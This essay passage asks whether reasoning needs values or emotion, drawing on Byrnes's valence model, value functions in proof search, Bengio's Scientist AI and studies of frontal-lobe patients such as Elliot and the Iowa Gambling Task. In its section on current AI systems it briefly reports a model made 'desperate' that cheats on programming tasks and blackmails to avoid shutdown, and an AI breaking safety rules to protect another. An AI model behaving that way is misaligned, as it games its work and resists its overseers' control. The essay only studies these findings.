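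An engineer could speed the machine up with better rules, such as applying the definitions first, and could tell it which theorem to look for. A pocket calculator doesn't need a reason to multiply 17 by 23, because the user has chosen the problem and the designer has decided when the calculation ends. Somebody else could likewise choose the valueless reasoner's problems and tell it when to stop, but it would still have to choose its own steps. To do that well, it has to notice when a line of argument isn't making progress, and progress only makes sense relative to the theorem it is looking for.

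A reasoner that chose which theorems to prove would need even more. It might prefer theorems that are short to state and hard to prove, which is a crude measure of how interesting a theorem is. If it then changed its methods to find more such theorems, it would be valuing in the thin sense, because it would be ranking results and choosing means to them.

### How a brain might select its thoughts

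*Valence & Normativity* offers a theory of how people solve the selection problem, based on a model of thoughts and valence signals. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, sets out the model's basic mechanism in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023).

Suppose a student is trying to solve 3*x* = 12. One part of her brain, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, produces the thought of subtracting 3 from both sides. Another part gives this thought a negative valence, so her brain discards it, and the Thought Generator produces another, partly at random: dividing both sides by 3. This thought gets a positive valence, so it stays, gets stronger and leads to the next one. If the thought includes a plan to move, such as writing down *x* = 4, she will probably carry it out.

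Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that swims straight ahead, then tumbles into a new, random direction. Positive valence means "carry on", and negative valence means "try something else". He suspects that valence descends from a signal that steered our worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

Byrnes traces all valence back to *innate drives*, which are circuits built by the genome that give out a positive or negative signal in certain situations, such as eating when hungry or being in pain. The brain also learns to guess the valence of a thought from the valences of similar past thoughts and of whatever usually came next. Suppose the student's teacher praises her whenever she solves an equation. An innate drive to feel liked gives a positive valence to whatever she is thinking about then. After a while, the solution gets a positive valence before any praise arrives, and later so does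 the step that usually leads to a solution. Years afterwards, she may do algebra even when nobody is there to praise her.

*Valence & Normativity* points out that an innate drive isn't itself a goal. The goal of solving an equation is made of concepts the student had to learn, while the drive is more like a small machine that emits a signal without representing any equation. But a person born without innate drives would have nothing from which to learn valences. If Byrnes is right, such a person presumably couldn't keep the good step and drop the bad one, and so couldn't do algebra at all.

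The model may make it too easy to say that every voluntary thought has positive valence. Byrnes says that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost tautological. If somebody does something she dreads, some aspect of it must have motivated her, even if it was only the idea of getting it over with. Used in this way, the claim can't be wrong, but Byrnes also makes a claim about anatomy that could be. He thinks that many systems in the brain contribute to *one* signal, which real neurons carry and which determines whether a thought survives. If neuroscientists found several such signals and nothing that combined them, he would have to revise the model.

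### Doing without the feeling

Thinking could depend on valence in this sense without depending on affect. Subtracting 3 was just a bad plan, and Byrnes says the thought of it wasn't particularly unpleasant.

People can usually feel whether a thought appeals to them. Byrnes explains this by giving valence two roles. The valence signal determines whether a thought is kept or discarded, and a copy of the signal goes to the Thought Generator as a sensory input, like information about heart rate or temperature. The copy lets us feel the valence of our thoughts and learn to predict it. The brain can also represent a valence that isn't steering it, as when you imagine how motivated you would be in some other situation.

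Byrnes doesn't discuss an emotionless reasoner, but his model suggests a way to make one. Suppose a surgeon could cut the connection that carries the copy and leave the signal alone. The student would still drop the idea of subtracting 3 and keep the idea of dividing, because nothing in the model requires a feeling for the selection to work. But she wouldn't feel drawn to one idea or put off by the other. She would probably be worse at predicting her own choices, since she would have to learn about them by watching what she did. The surgery might not remove all her affect, because Byrnes treats pleasure and pain as separate signals with their own feelings.

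### A search with and without a value function

AI researchers have a similar device. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought a high reward. In the simplest form, the system gets a reward only after it offers a solution, which might take thousands of steps. A *value function* estimates along the way how well things are going. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, gives the example of chess, where you can lose a piece and know you have made a mistake without finishing the game.

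Suppose a program is looking for a proof that takes six steps, and at every step there are ten things it could try. There are one million (10⁶) possible sequences, and without a value function the program may have to try nearly all of them. A value function lets it score the ten options at each point and keep only the best two. It then continues from one position at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and so on, for a total of 63 positions and 630 scored options. The proof will be among the 64 complete sequences that remain if the value function ranks the right step first or second every time, and the program will miss it otherwise.

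The program can also learn from a disappointment before it has finished. Suppose it can begin a certain kind of problem with a proof by contradiction, which it gives a 0.6 chance of success, or by dividing the problem into cases, which it gives 0.2. It tries contradiction. After a few steps it reaches a position that it scores at only 0.1, so it goes back and tries cases. It also moves its estimate for contradiction halfway towards what it found:

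0.6 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.35.

On the next problem of the same kind, the program will still begin with contradiction, because 0.35 is more than 0.2. If the same thing happens again, the estimate falls to 0.225, and after a third poor result it falls to about 0.16. From then on the program begins with cases. It switches only because one number has fallen below another, though an observer might say it had become discouraged with contradiction.

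Sutskever suggests that emotions do something like this for people. He had read about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and became extremely bad at making decisions. He says evolution may have built in emotions that adjust the human value function in some important way. He also thinks emotions are fairly simple compared with what we learn, and that this simplicity makes them useful in a very wide range of situations, including modern ones. But they can still go wrong, as hunger does, if it counts as an emotion, when people are surrounded by food.

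Sutskever makes this suggestion cautiously, and only about people. When Patel asks what the machine equivalent of emotions would be, he says that it should be some kind of value function, but that there isn't a great analogy yet because value functions don't play a very prominent role in current methods. He also says that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, "just more slowly".

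That last remark helps the valueless reasoner less than it appears to. In the search for a six-step proof, the program without a value function had to try up to a million sequences instead of scoring 630 options. A computer could manage that, but for a long proof, "more slowly" could mean longer than the universe will last. The reinforcement learning that Sutskever describes also still has a grade at the end, so taking away the value function removes the early estimates of success but leaves the standard of success in place. If the grade were zero whatever the program did, an accurate value function would be zero everywhere too, and it couldn't guide the search.

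### Thinking with no motive to think

Perhaps a mind could have one thought after another without any signal that favoured some of them. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a pure thinker that has never had any senses or even mental images. It begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that whatever we can conceive of at first sight is possible unless we find a specific reason why not. We would have such a reason if we discovered that all thinking depends on a hidden process that needs the senses. He considers several theories of this sort and finds none convincing.

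He was arguing about the senses, not motivation. But someone could use the same argument for a pure thinker that also lacks values, since at first sight we can conceive of that too. The selection problem is the obvious reason such a thinker might still be impossible. If nothing in the thinker favoured one thought over another, it is hard to see how it would get from the first line of Euclid's proof to the second. This is a reason to share Chalmers's doubt about a brute disposition to think.

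Simple thoughts do seem to come this way. A man lying awake with an advertising jingle in his head isn't replaying it because he wants to, and he may badly want it to stop. Byrnes's model also allows some thoughts to persist without positive valence. Anxious thoughts, for example, keep coming back although their valence is negative. He attributes this to involuntary attention, which he considers a separate brain mechanism.

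Jingles and worries mostly repeat themselves, though, and a proof has to reach a conclusion. A brute disposition could produce a proof if the thoughts happened to come in the right order, just as a music box plays a tune without preferring one note to another. But a music box plays only the tunes built into it, whereas a good mathematician can deal with a problem that nobody has prepared her for. Her next thought therefore has to depend on the problem in the right way, and we need some account of how a brute disposition could make that happen.

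### Learning to predict

Language models have something fairly close to a brute disposition to have the next thought, and it responds to the problem. In the first stage of training, a program has the model predict the next word or part of a word in a passage of text, then adjusts the model slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue a half-finished proof that nobody has written before. At each point it calculates how probable the various continuations are, and a simple rule picks one.

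A language model predicting the next word ranks the possible words by how likely each is to come next in the text. It doesn't have to compare what would happen if it wrote each of them. Similarly, a weather forecaster can rank rain as more likely than sunshine without preferring rain.

A model trained only to predict text may still pick up something like goals, because the people who wrote the text had goals. If a story is about a man who wants to stay alive, predicting the next sentence well means predicting what such a man would do. A model that continues the story in his voice, and can also send emails or run programs, may start doing what he would do. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain some otherwise puzzling misbehaviour by AI systems, including cases where one system broke safety rules to protect another. So even a language model that hasn't been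 trained to do tasks isn't a clear example of a reasoner without goals.

### A scientist that doesn't want anything

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. They propose it for safety, because they fear that very capable systems with goals would be hard to control. If it worked, it would also be close to a reasoner that did science without having values. They argue that a system can model people who plan and deceive without planning or deceiving anyone itself, as a historian can explain a general's strategy without wanting to win his war.

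*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, might learn. The paper calls the Predictor *disinterested* because it has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

The first is to separate what people say from what is true. If Anna writes that red is the best colour, the training data record only that Anna wrote it. The Predictor has to assign a separate probability to the claim being true. It therefore learns to treat somebody's expression of a goal as a fact about that person that needs explaining, and training does not encourage it to talk as if the goal were its own.

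The second is to keep the effects of its predictions from influencing its training. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Rewarding the system for this accuracy would encourage forecasts that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor only on a fixed collection of data, so that it could never be rewarded for its forecast about the bank. If someone asked, it could still predict that publishing the forecast would cause a panic.

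This doesn't rule out goals appearing by accident, and the 2026 paper tries to put an upper limit on the risk. It calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would make some serious harm too likely, even after a safety check. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most the proportion of dangerous ones among Predictors with similar errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that proportion. If one in a billion were dangerous, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, and the argument depends on both the proportion and the factor being small. The paper also gives requirements for the step that separates people's claims from facts, but no finished method for carrying it out.

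How such a system would find a proof matters for the selection problem. The Predictor has a partner, the Explainer, which suggests statements that may be relevant to a question. If asked whether a conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how probable each statement in the sketch is. This resembles Byrnes's Thought Generator and valence signal, except that the score reflects how likely a statement is to be true, not whether to carry on. A step could score badly because it is probably false, even if nothing in the system wants a proof.

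The Explainer can't choose statements by truth alone. "7 is prime or the moon is made of cheese" is true, but it wouldn't help Euclid prove a theorem. The Explainer has to suggest statements that are relevant to a question somebody has asked. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept this. They would handle tasks that require agency, such as creative thought, in separate code that people can inspect, and use the Predictor to check what that code does. Deciding which conjectures are worth a year's work would presumably be left to that code or to the human scientists.

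Experiments raise the same issue. According to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, probabilistic predictions are enough for designing experiments, without an agent that learns by pursuing rewards. A system could certainly calculate which of two experiments would leave it less uncertain about a theory without caring about the theory. Reporting the answer is only making a prediction, but a system that goes on to run the more informative experiment, and looks for another way when the equipment breaks, has begun to pursue knowledge. So Scientist AI, if it can be built, would show that part of a system can do a great deal of reasoning without wanting anything. Whether the whole system wants anything depends on where we draw its boundary, including whether we count the person asking the questions as part of it.

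### Shaped by an objective

A critic could say that even the Predictor has a goal, which is to be accurate. Its engineers chose a measure of error and repeatedly adjusted the system to reduce it, so the critic would conclude that it values accuracy.

This confuses an objective that shaped a system with a goal that the system has. Breeders have selected pugs for flat faces over generations, but no pug wants a flat face or would do anything to get one. Similarly, training may leave a system with the habit of predicting accurately but no tendency to take steps to make its predictions accurate.

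We can tell the two apart by giving the system a new way to reach the supposed goal. Suppose a weather program has forecast rain for tomorrow, and we connect it to a machine that can make rain and tell it that rain will make its forecast correct. A program with the *goal* of being accurate would have a reason to switch the machine on, while a program that training has merely shaped to be accurate would leave the machine off, though it might raise its estimate of the chance that someone else will use it. Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor of the second kind. They don't deny that training could produce the first kind, so they need the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

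Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, yet humans have many goals that have nothing to do with descendants. So from the fact that a system was trained on some objective, we can't conclude either that it has that goal or that it has no goals.

Search rules are a harder case for anyone who thinks that good reasoning needs no values. The program with the value function compared proof by contradiction with proof by cases, and switched when its information changed. If we reversed its scores, it would pursue failed proofs just as skillfully. It therefore has thin values, by the same test that a chess program passes. These values are very narrow, because the program ranks only positions in a proof, and being unplugged halfway through would make no difference to it. But it prefers some things to others while it is running, so it isn't a valueless reasoner in the strict sense.

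That leaves two ways for a strictly valueless reasoner to do mathematics. It can go through the possibilities in a fixed order, which is impractical for long problems, or it can have such good dispositions that it seldom needs to search. The second would be like a mathematician to whom the right step occurs every time. The more often its first ideas are wrong, the more it needs a way to drop them, and the harder it becomes to say that it doesn't rank anything.

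### What current AI systems add

Language models can now prove theorems that no mathematician had proved before, so a mind unlike ours can do mathematics at a high level. But they aren't examples of the valueless reasoner. After training them to predict text, developers usually train them further by reinforcement learning on problems with gradable answers. A model working on a hard problem will try one approach, drop it when it isn't working and try another. That looks like at least the narrow valuing of the search program.

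These programs might be examples of the *emotionless* reasoner, but nobody knows. Chalmers says that some people have proposed equating affect with reward, or expected reward, in a reinforcement learning system. On that proposal, a value function would be close to a feeling, and the program that gave up on proof by contradiction might really have been a little discouraged. But he finds little consensus about this, and he takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will be conscious before they have any affect. If these programs have no affect, they show that good mathematics doesn't require it. But finding affect in them wouldn't show that mathematics does require it, because the affect might play no part in their reasoning.

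Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for broader preferences by giving language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and making them say which they preferred. They asked each question in both orders, then tried to assign every outcome a utility that would predict the answers. These utilities predicted the answers of more capable models better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the proportion was below 1 per cent.

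Such consistent answers are unlikely to be noise, but they are weaker evidence of values than they seem. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes even if they had no preference. A model that always picked the first outcome listed would produce a tie when asked in both orders, and the method would count this as indifference even though the model may not have compared the outcomes. A model could also be consistent because it had learned to predict what a sensible person would say. To show that the ranking belongs to the model in the thin sense, we would need evidence that it guides what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

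Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve, and to blackmail someone in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. This suggests that the patterns influence the model's behavior as well as accompanying its words about emotion.

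One explanation is that the model learned from human writing how desperate people behave, and the pattern makes it behave like them. If so, it has copied the part of desperation that affects behaviour, and the experiment would have had the same result whether or not the model felt desperate.

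## What brain injury shows about emotion, drive and choice

People with brain injuries can say what they feel, and researchers can compare this with what they do, whereas nobody can yet check whether a language model feels desperate. Writers who think that nobody could decide anything without emotion usually rely on patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. Greene and Haidt (2002) wrote that these patients' troubles suggest normal decision-making is more emotional and less reasoned than many had believed. If the stronger claim that decisions are impossible without emotion is true, a reasoner that lost all its feelings would also lose its ability to choose, however clever it was.

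### Elliot

The best-known of these patients is a man whom Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), calls Elliot. Medical papers call him EVR, and he closely resembles the man Sutskever had read about. Before his illness he was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

Then a tumour the size of a small orange grew above his nasal cavities and pressed both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot lost much of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. The damage was greater on the right, but the regions that control movement and language were intact.

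His intelligence seemed intact too. His IQ was in the superior range, and he did well on tests of memory, attention and language. He also did as well as anyone on a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule partway through and the patient has to notice and switch. Damasio had expected him to fail it, because people with frontal damage often keep following the old rule. Elliot could also make sensible estimates of things like the number of giraffes in New York City.

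But he did his job very badly. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to order them by date, size or relevance to the case. Or he would stop sorting and spend the day reading one of them carefully. He lost this job and then others. Despite his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, briefly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

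Damasio took some time to notice that anything was wrong with Elliot's emotions. Elliot described his own ruin with detachment, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. After one of many sessions viewing pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer caused any reaction, positive or negative.

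Elliot was not an emotionless reasoner. He occasionally lost his temper, though he calmed down quickly, and he had a quiet sense of humour. He also dropped tasks for others that he found more captivating. The evidence shows only that his feelings were much weaker than before his illness. He wasn't a valueless reasoner either, because he kept starting businesses and collecting things, even if most of what he collected was junk. He also still made decisions, such as investing in the business in which he lost his savings.

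### Good answers on paper

One explanation of Elliot's behaviour is that he had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested this with five tasks, most of them about imaginary social situations.

In the first test, Elliot had to think of ways a man who had broken his wife's flower pot could keep her from getting angry. He suggested as many relevant solutions as healthy people did. In another, he had to say what might happen after a bank teller handed over too much money, and he considered the consequences more often than the comparison group did. He could also explain how a newcomer might make friends in a neighbourhood and pick out the cartoon that showed how a social situation would probably turn out. Finally, he had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. Examiners rate people's reasons on a five-stage scale, and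 Elliot scored between the fourth and fifth stages. By the age of 36, about nine in ten middle-class American men have reached the third or fourth stage, and about one in ten has reached the fifth.

Only the last task required Elliot to make a choice, and that choice had no consequences for him. At the end of one session, after listing many good options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

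This remark seems to support the Humean view. Elliot could see what each option would lead to, but he still didn't know which to take. Damasio suspected that cold-bloodedness kept Elliot from giving different values to different options, making his "decision-making landscape" "hopelessly flat". If it had been completely flat, he would have been like the reasoner whose umbrella table contains only zeros.

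But this doesn't fit what Elliot did at work. If he had valued all his options equally, he would have had no reason to leave the sorting for a document that interested him more. It seems more likely that he still ranked things, but gave too much weight to whatever was in front of him and too little to his larger aims. Damasio also allowed that Elliot might have been unable to hold his options in mind long enough to choose between them, which would be a subtle defect of memory.

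The tests show that Elliot knew what makes a business partner unsuitable *in general*, but not whether he thought his own partner was unsuitable when he handed over the money. If he thought the deal was a good one, the fault was in his judgment rather than his motivation. So the tests don't quite establish that he judged correctly and failed to act on his judgments, as Smith thought depressed people do.

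### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio found the same combination of bad decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients he had studied with damage like Elliot's. He explained it with the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" comes from the Greek word for body). *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes how it is supposed to work.

Suppose Maria's cousin offers her a share in his restaurant. She once lost money to a charming relative and felt sick about it for weeks. As she considers the offer, her brain partly recreates that bodily state, which marks the offer as bad. She can then discard it and think carefully only about options that look promising. The signal may come from real changes in her gut, heart and muscles, or from her brain's simulation of them, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. On his view, people with ventromedial damage can't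 produce these markers when thinking about options. They have to weigh the costs and benefits of every option, which in most real situations would take far too long, so they dither or pick something that other people would have dismissed immediately.

Damasio allows that a somatic marker can work without the person noticing it. Such a marker is a valence signal without any affect, so the somatic marker hypothesis has the same limit as Eby's argument. It would predict poor decisions only for a reasoner that lacked both the signals and the feelings, and had nothing else to do their job.

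### Four decks of cards

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the *Iowa Gambling Task*, a card game that Damasio's laboratory developed. A player gets 2,000 dollars in play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a loss. The player knows that some decks are worse than others, but not how many turns there will be. The first ten cards in each deck follow a fixed order, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists. The totals below, in dollars, are for someone who takes every card from a single deck.

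| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150, 300, 200, 250 and 350 | +150 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1,250, on the ninth card | +800 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 50, five times | +250 | +250 |
| D | 50 | 250, on the tenth card | +400 | +250 |

Decks A and B lose money in the long run, and C and D make money. But B looks profitable for its first eight cards.

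According to Dunn and colleagues' summary of the Iowa research, 44 healthy people in a 1994 study gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot played several times and never learned. Two years later, the laboratory measured *skin conductance*, a common sign of arousal that rises when a person sweats slightly. Patients and healthy players both responded after winning or losing. But the healthy players also began to respond before taking a card, and more strongly when they were about to choose a bad deck. The patients didn't develop these anticipatory responses. The Iowa researchers interpreted the responses as somatic markers that warned healthy people away from the bad decks.

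In a third study in 1997, the researchers kept interrupting the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players seemed to start responding to the bad decks and avoiding them before they could express even a hunch about which ones were bad. About three in ten of them never worked out how the game worked but still played normally. Half of the patients did work it out but still played badly.

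That last result is the best evidence in the series that decisions need emotion, because these patients apparently had the knowledge and lacked only the warning, but there were only three of them.

### How much the players knew

If healthy people can describe the good decks by the time they start choosing them, no hidden signal is needed to explain their choices. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa questions were too vague to show what people knew. The Iowa researchers had asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and a player with a half-formed idea might not have mentioned it.

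Maia and McClelland gave the game to 40 students. Twenty of them answered the original questions. The other twenty had to rate each deck, say which one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimate its wins and losses. From these estimates, the experimenters could calculate what a player ought to expect from a deck. If she said that deck B paid 100 dollars a card, and that one card in ten lost 1,250 dollars, her own figures implied an average result of

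100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −25 dollars a card.

They also changed what counted as a good choice. They compared each choice with the player's own results from the decks so far, because someone who has seen only the first eight cards of deck B has good reason to choose it.

Each time Maia and McClelland asked, most players already knew that one of their two best decks was the best, and they knew this more reliably than they acted on it. When players chose well, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Only one player who wasn't choosing at random ever chose well without such figures, and her remarks showed that she understood the decks anyway. Maia and McClelland admit that the knowledge people can report may not be what guided their choices. But the results don't require an unconscious marker that guides choices before people have that knowledge.

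The Iowa group replied in Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They said their central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, not that unconscious signals can replace it. Dunn and colleagues consider this a retreat from the group's earlier writing. In the same reply, Bechara and colleagues pointed out that the hypothesis was meant to explain the very gap between what players knew and what they did. This is a fair point about the patients but a weaker one about the healthy students, who may have kept choosing cards to see whether a deck they thought was bad would improve.

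### What the sweat measured

The anticipatory sweat responses are also hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest wins and losses, so a player might sweat because the stakes are high. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomb and others that gave the good decks the larger sums instead. People still chose mostly from the good decks, but they now sweated more before taking a card from them. The Iowa group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. If so, the sweat response alone doesn't indicate whether to take the card, and a player would need some further signal to decide.

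Another experiment divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players responded more strongly before choosing a bad deck than before choosing a good one. The moderate players learned the game without this difference, so it can't be necessary for learning, unless they had bodily signals that nobody measured.

A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, whose nerves no longer produce normal automatic responses such as sweating, did better at the game than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck did about as well as healthy people. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that facial muscles and hormones still carried signals to the brain, or that the "as-if" loop took over. Dunn and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to find anyone with all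 these routes blocked, which makes the hypothesis very hard to disprove.

A patient known as RMB had frontal damage that included part of the region above the eye sockets. He played the game badly, like the Iowa patients, but he described normal feelings about emotional pictures, and his body responded to them normally. If even a few patients are like him, frontal damage can impair choices in the game without dulling emotions.

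### Shuffling the decks

The patients' trouble with the game may have more to do with the order of the cards than with emotion. Because deck B starts so well, a player first has to learn to prefer it and then learn to stop preferring it. To find out which step the patients couldn't manage, Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, reordered the same cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Maia and McClelland report that patients with ventromedial damage then played as well overall as healthy people.

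The patients could tell good options from bad ones when the first cards didn't mislead them. This is a serious problem for the claim that they couldn't do so without somatic markers. It also counts against Damasio's colleagues' description of the patients as having "myopia for the future". As Maia and McClelland point out, the game has no delayed losses. A card from deck B either brings a loss at once or brings none, so even somebody who never looked beyond the next card could learn to avoid the deck.

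The alternative explanation is that the patients have difficulty with reversals. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and others, people gained a point for touching one pattern on a screen and lost a point for touching another. Then the experimenters swapped which pattern gained a point and which lost one. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed, but they didn't change what they did. Fellows and Farah found the same difficulty in patients with damage only to the ventromedial region. In both studies, the patients who had the most trouble with reversals also had the most trouble in daily life.

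Elliot's skill at sorting cards by changing rules is therefore puzzling, but nothing in that test had rewarded him before the rule changed. He may have found it easy to replace a rule but hard to stop pursuing something that had once been rewarding. This would help to explain why he understood his friends' warnings but went on with a business deal that had started well, though nobody has shown that this is what happened to him.

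On the reversal account, the patients do have values that guide them. When deck B wins, they rank it higher and choose it. When it starts to lose, they either don't lower it enough or lower it but keep choosing it. Neither fault obviously involves feeling. A search program could have the first fault if its programmer let good results raise an option's score but didn't let bad results lower it.

### Contradictory preferences

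The gambling task tests memory, learning, arithmetic and attitudes to risk together, and people with damage higher up in the frontal lobes also do badly at it. About one in five healthy adults do too, according to Dunn and colleagues. Asking someone which of two things he prefers is a better way to learn whether he can rank options at all, because it leaves out these other factors.

In 2007, Fellows and Farah gave people a series of paired options, with no luck or hidden penalties involved, and looked for contradictions, such as preferring soup to salad, salad to a sandwich, and the sandwich to soup. People with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than healthy people, while people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not. In a review from the same year, *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, Fellows describes the region as representing evaluative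 information, which could influence both simple and complex goal-directed behaviour.

This result bears more directly on valuing than the card game results do, because it concerns thin valuing. It suggests that a particular part of the brain helps keep a person's ranking of options stable, and that someone can lose some of this stability and still be able to describe the options.

Reduced emotion might still explain the contradictory choices. If a man no longer feels much about soup or sandwiches, they may be nearly tied for him, and he may be picking arbitrarily. We could test this with the coupon we used to distinguish Maria's indifference from her incomplete preferences. If attaching five euros to the soup makes him take it every time, he was probably close to indifferent before. If he still contradicts himself when one option is clearly better by his own account, something is wrong with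 how he compares them. The first result would fit Damasio's flat landscape better, though it would also mean that the patient could rank the options consistently when money was involved.

### An empty mind

Other people no longer start things after a brain injury. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a 2019 case report, calls this syndrome *loss of psychic self-activation*. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called it *auto-activation deficit*, and his colleague Michel Habib called it *athymhormia*. The usual cause is damage to the *basal ganglia* on both sides of the brain. These clusters of cells deep under the cortex help to start and select actions.

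These patients hardly move or speak unless somebody prompts them. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes people who stay quietly in one place all day. They lose interest in things they used to care about, and many say their minds are empty. Outside stimulation temporarily relieves their inertia. Many also have trouble with planning and other kinds of mental control, but some show no cognitive impairment on tests.

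A retired accountant with the syndrome might sit in his armchair from breakfast until noon. If his daughter asked him to check her tax return, he could find the mistake on the second page and explain it clearly, but when she left the room he would go back to sitting there with nothing on his mind. He can still reason, but he no longer does so without being prompted.

Elliot also needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning, but he threw himself into one new hobby or business after another, which the accountant would never do. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois distinguish several kinds of apathy by where they think the damage is. They associate an emotional kind with the lower and inner frontal lobes, roughly where Elliot's damage was, and loss of auto-activation mainly with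 the deep structures. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* explains that, in their view, a patient with loss of auto-activation can still process the emotional side of a situation but has lost the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would get it. The damage stops the basal ganglia from amplifying a signal that helps the frontal lobes select thoughts and actions.

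If they are right, *drive*, the push that gets a person from knowing about an option to starting on it, can fail separately from emotion. But the evidence for a clean separation isn't good. Clinicians usually find that these patients' emotions are flat too, with weak, brief reactions and little pleasure in anything. A patient who barely speaks may also feel more than he shows. The rats that lost their dopamine are better evidence of a separation, because they stopped pursuing food but still seemed to like its taste.

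Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied one such rare patient, who had small areas of damage on both sides of the basal ganglia and profound apathy. They measured his decisions by his eye movements and found that rewards had little effect on him. Treatment with a drug that acts on the dopamine system reversed this. He had therefore probably kept at least some of what he had learned about what was worth having, but the injury had stopped that knowledge from motivating him.

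This is the closest medical case to the valueless reasoner. Like Kai, Eby's undead assassin, the accountant acts only when somebody asks him to. His empty mind also fits the suspicion that thinking needs something to select thoughts. Byrnes's model would predict roughly this if the valence signal became too weak to keep any thought going. A question from someone else would then replace the signal by giving him a problem to work on.

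But this doesn't show that he reasons without values once his daughter has asked him. When he checks the tax return, he looks for mistakes and ignores the colour of the paper, so he ranks some findings above others during the task. He also answers her when he could stay silent, perhaps because he wants to help her or perhaps from habit, as people shake an offered hand. The syndrome therefore suggests that a person can keep the ability to reason while losing nearly all motivation to use it, which is much less strange than reasoning without ranking anything.

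### From patients to Vulcans

All these patients had feelings and values before they were injured. Elliot learned what a good marriage and a good business were like while he could still enjoy them, and his sensible answers in Saver's tasks may depend on that. Studying someone who never had normal emotions would be more informative. Damasio describes a patient from 1948 whose frontal lobes were damaged around the time of birth and whose behaviour was always abnormal. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* reports on an eight-year-old who had lost almost all of both frontal lobes. The child retained considerable social and emotional function but had impaired abstract thinking and mental control. Neither case resembles a being with an excellent mind and no feelings.

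A brain injury also doesn't remove one ability and leave the rest intact. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reconstructs the injury of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848 and afterwards became unreliable and reckless. The rod broke long connections between his frontal lobes and other regions, including some involved in memory. When someone with damage like this feels less and makes worse decisions, the weaker feelings may have caused the bad decisions. The injury may also have damaged one region that supports both feeling and deciding, or cut two separate connections that run side by side.

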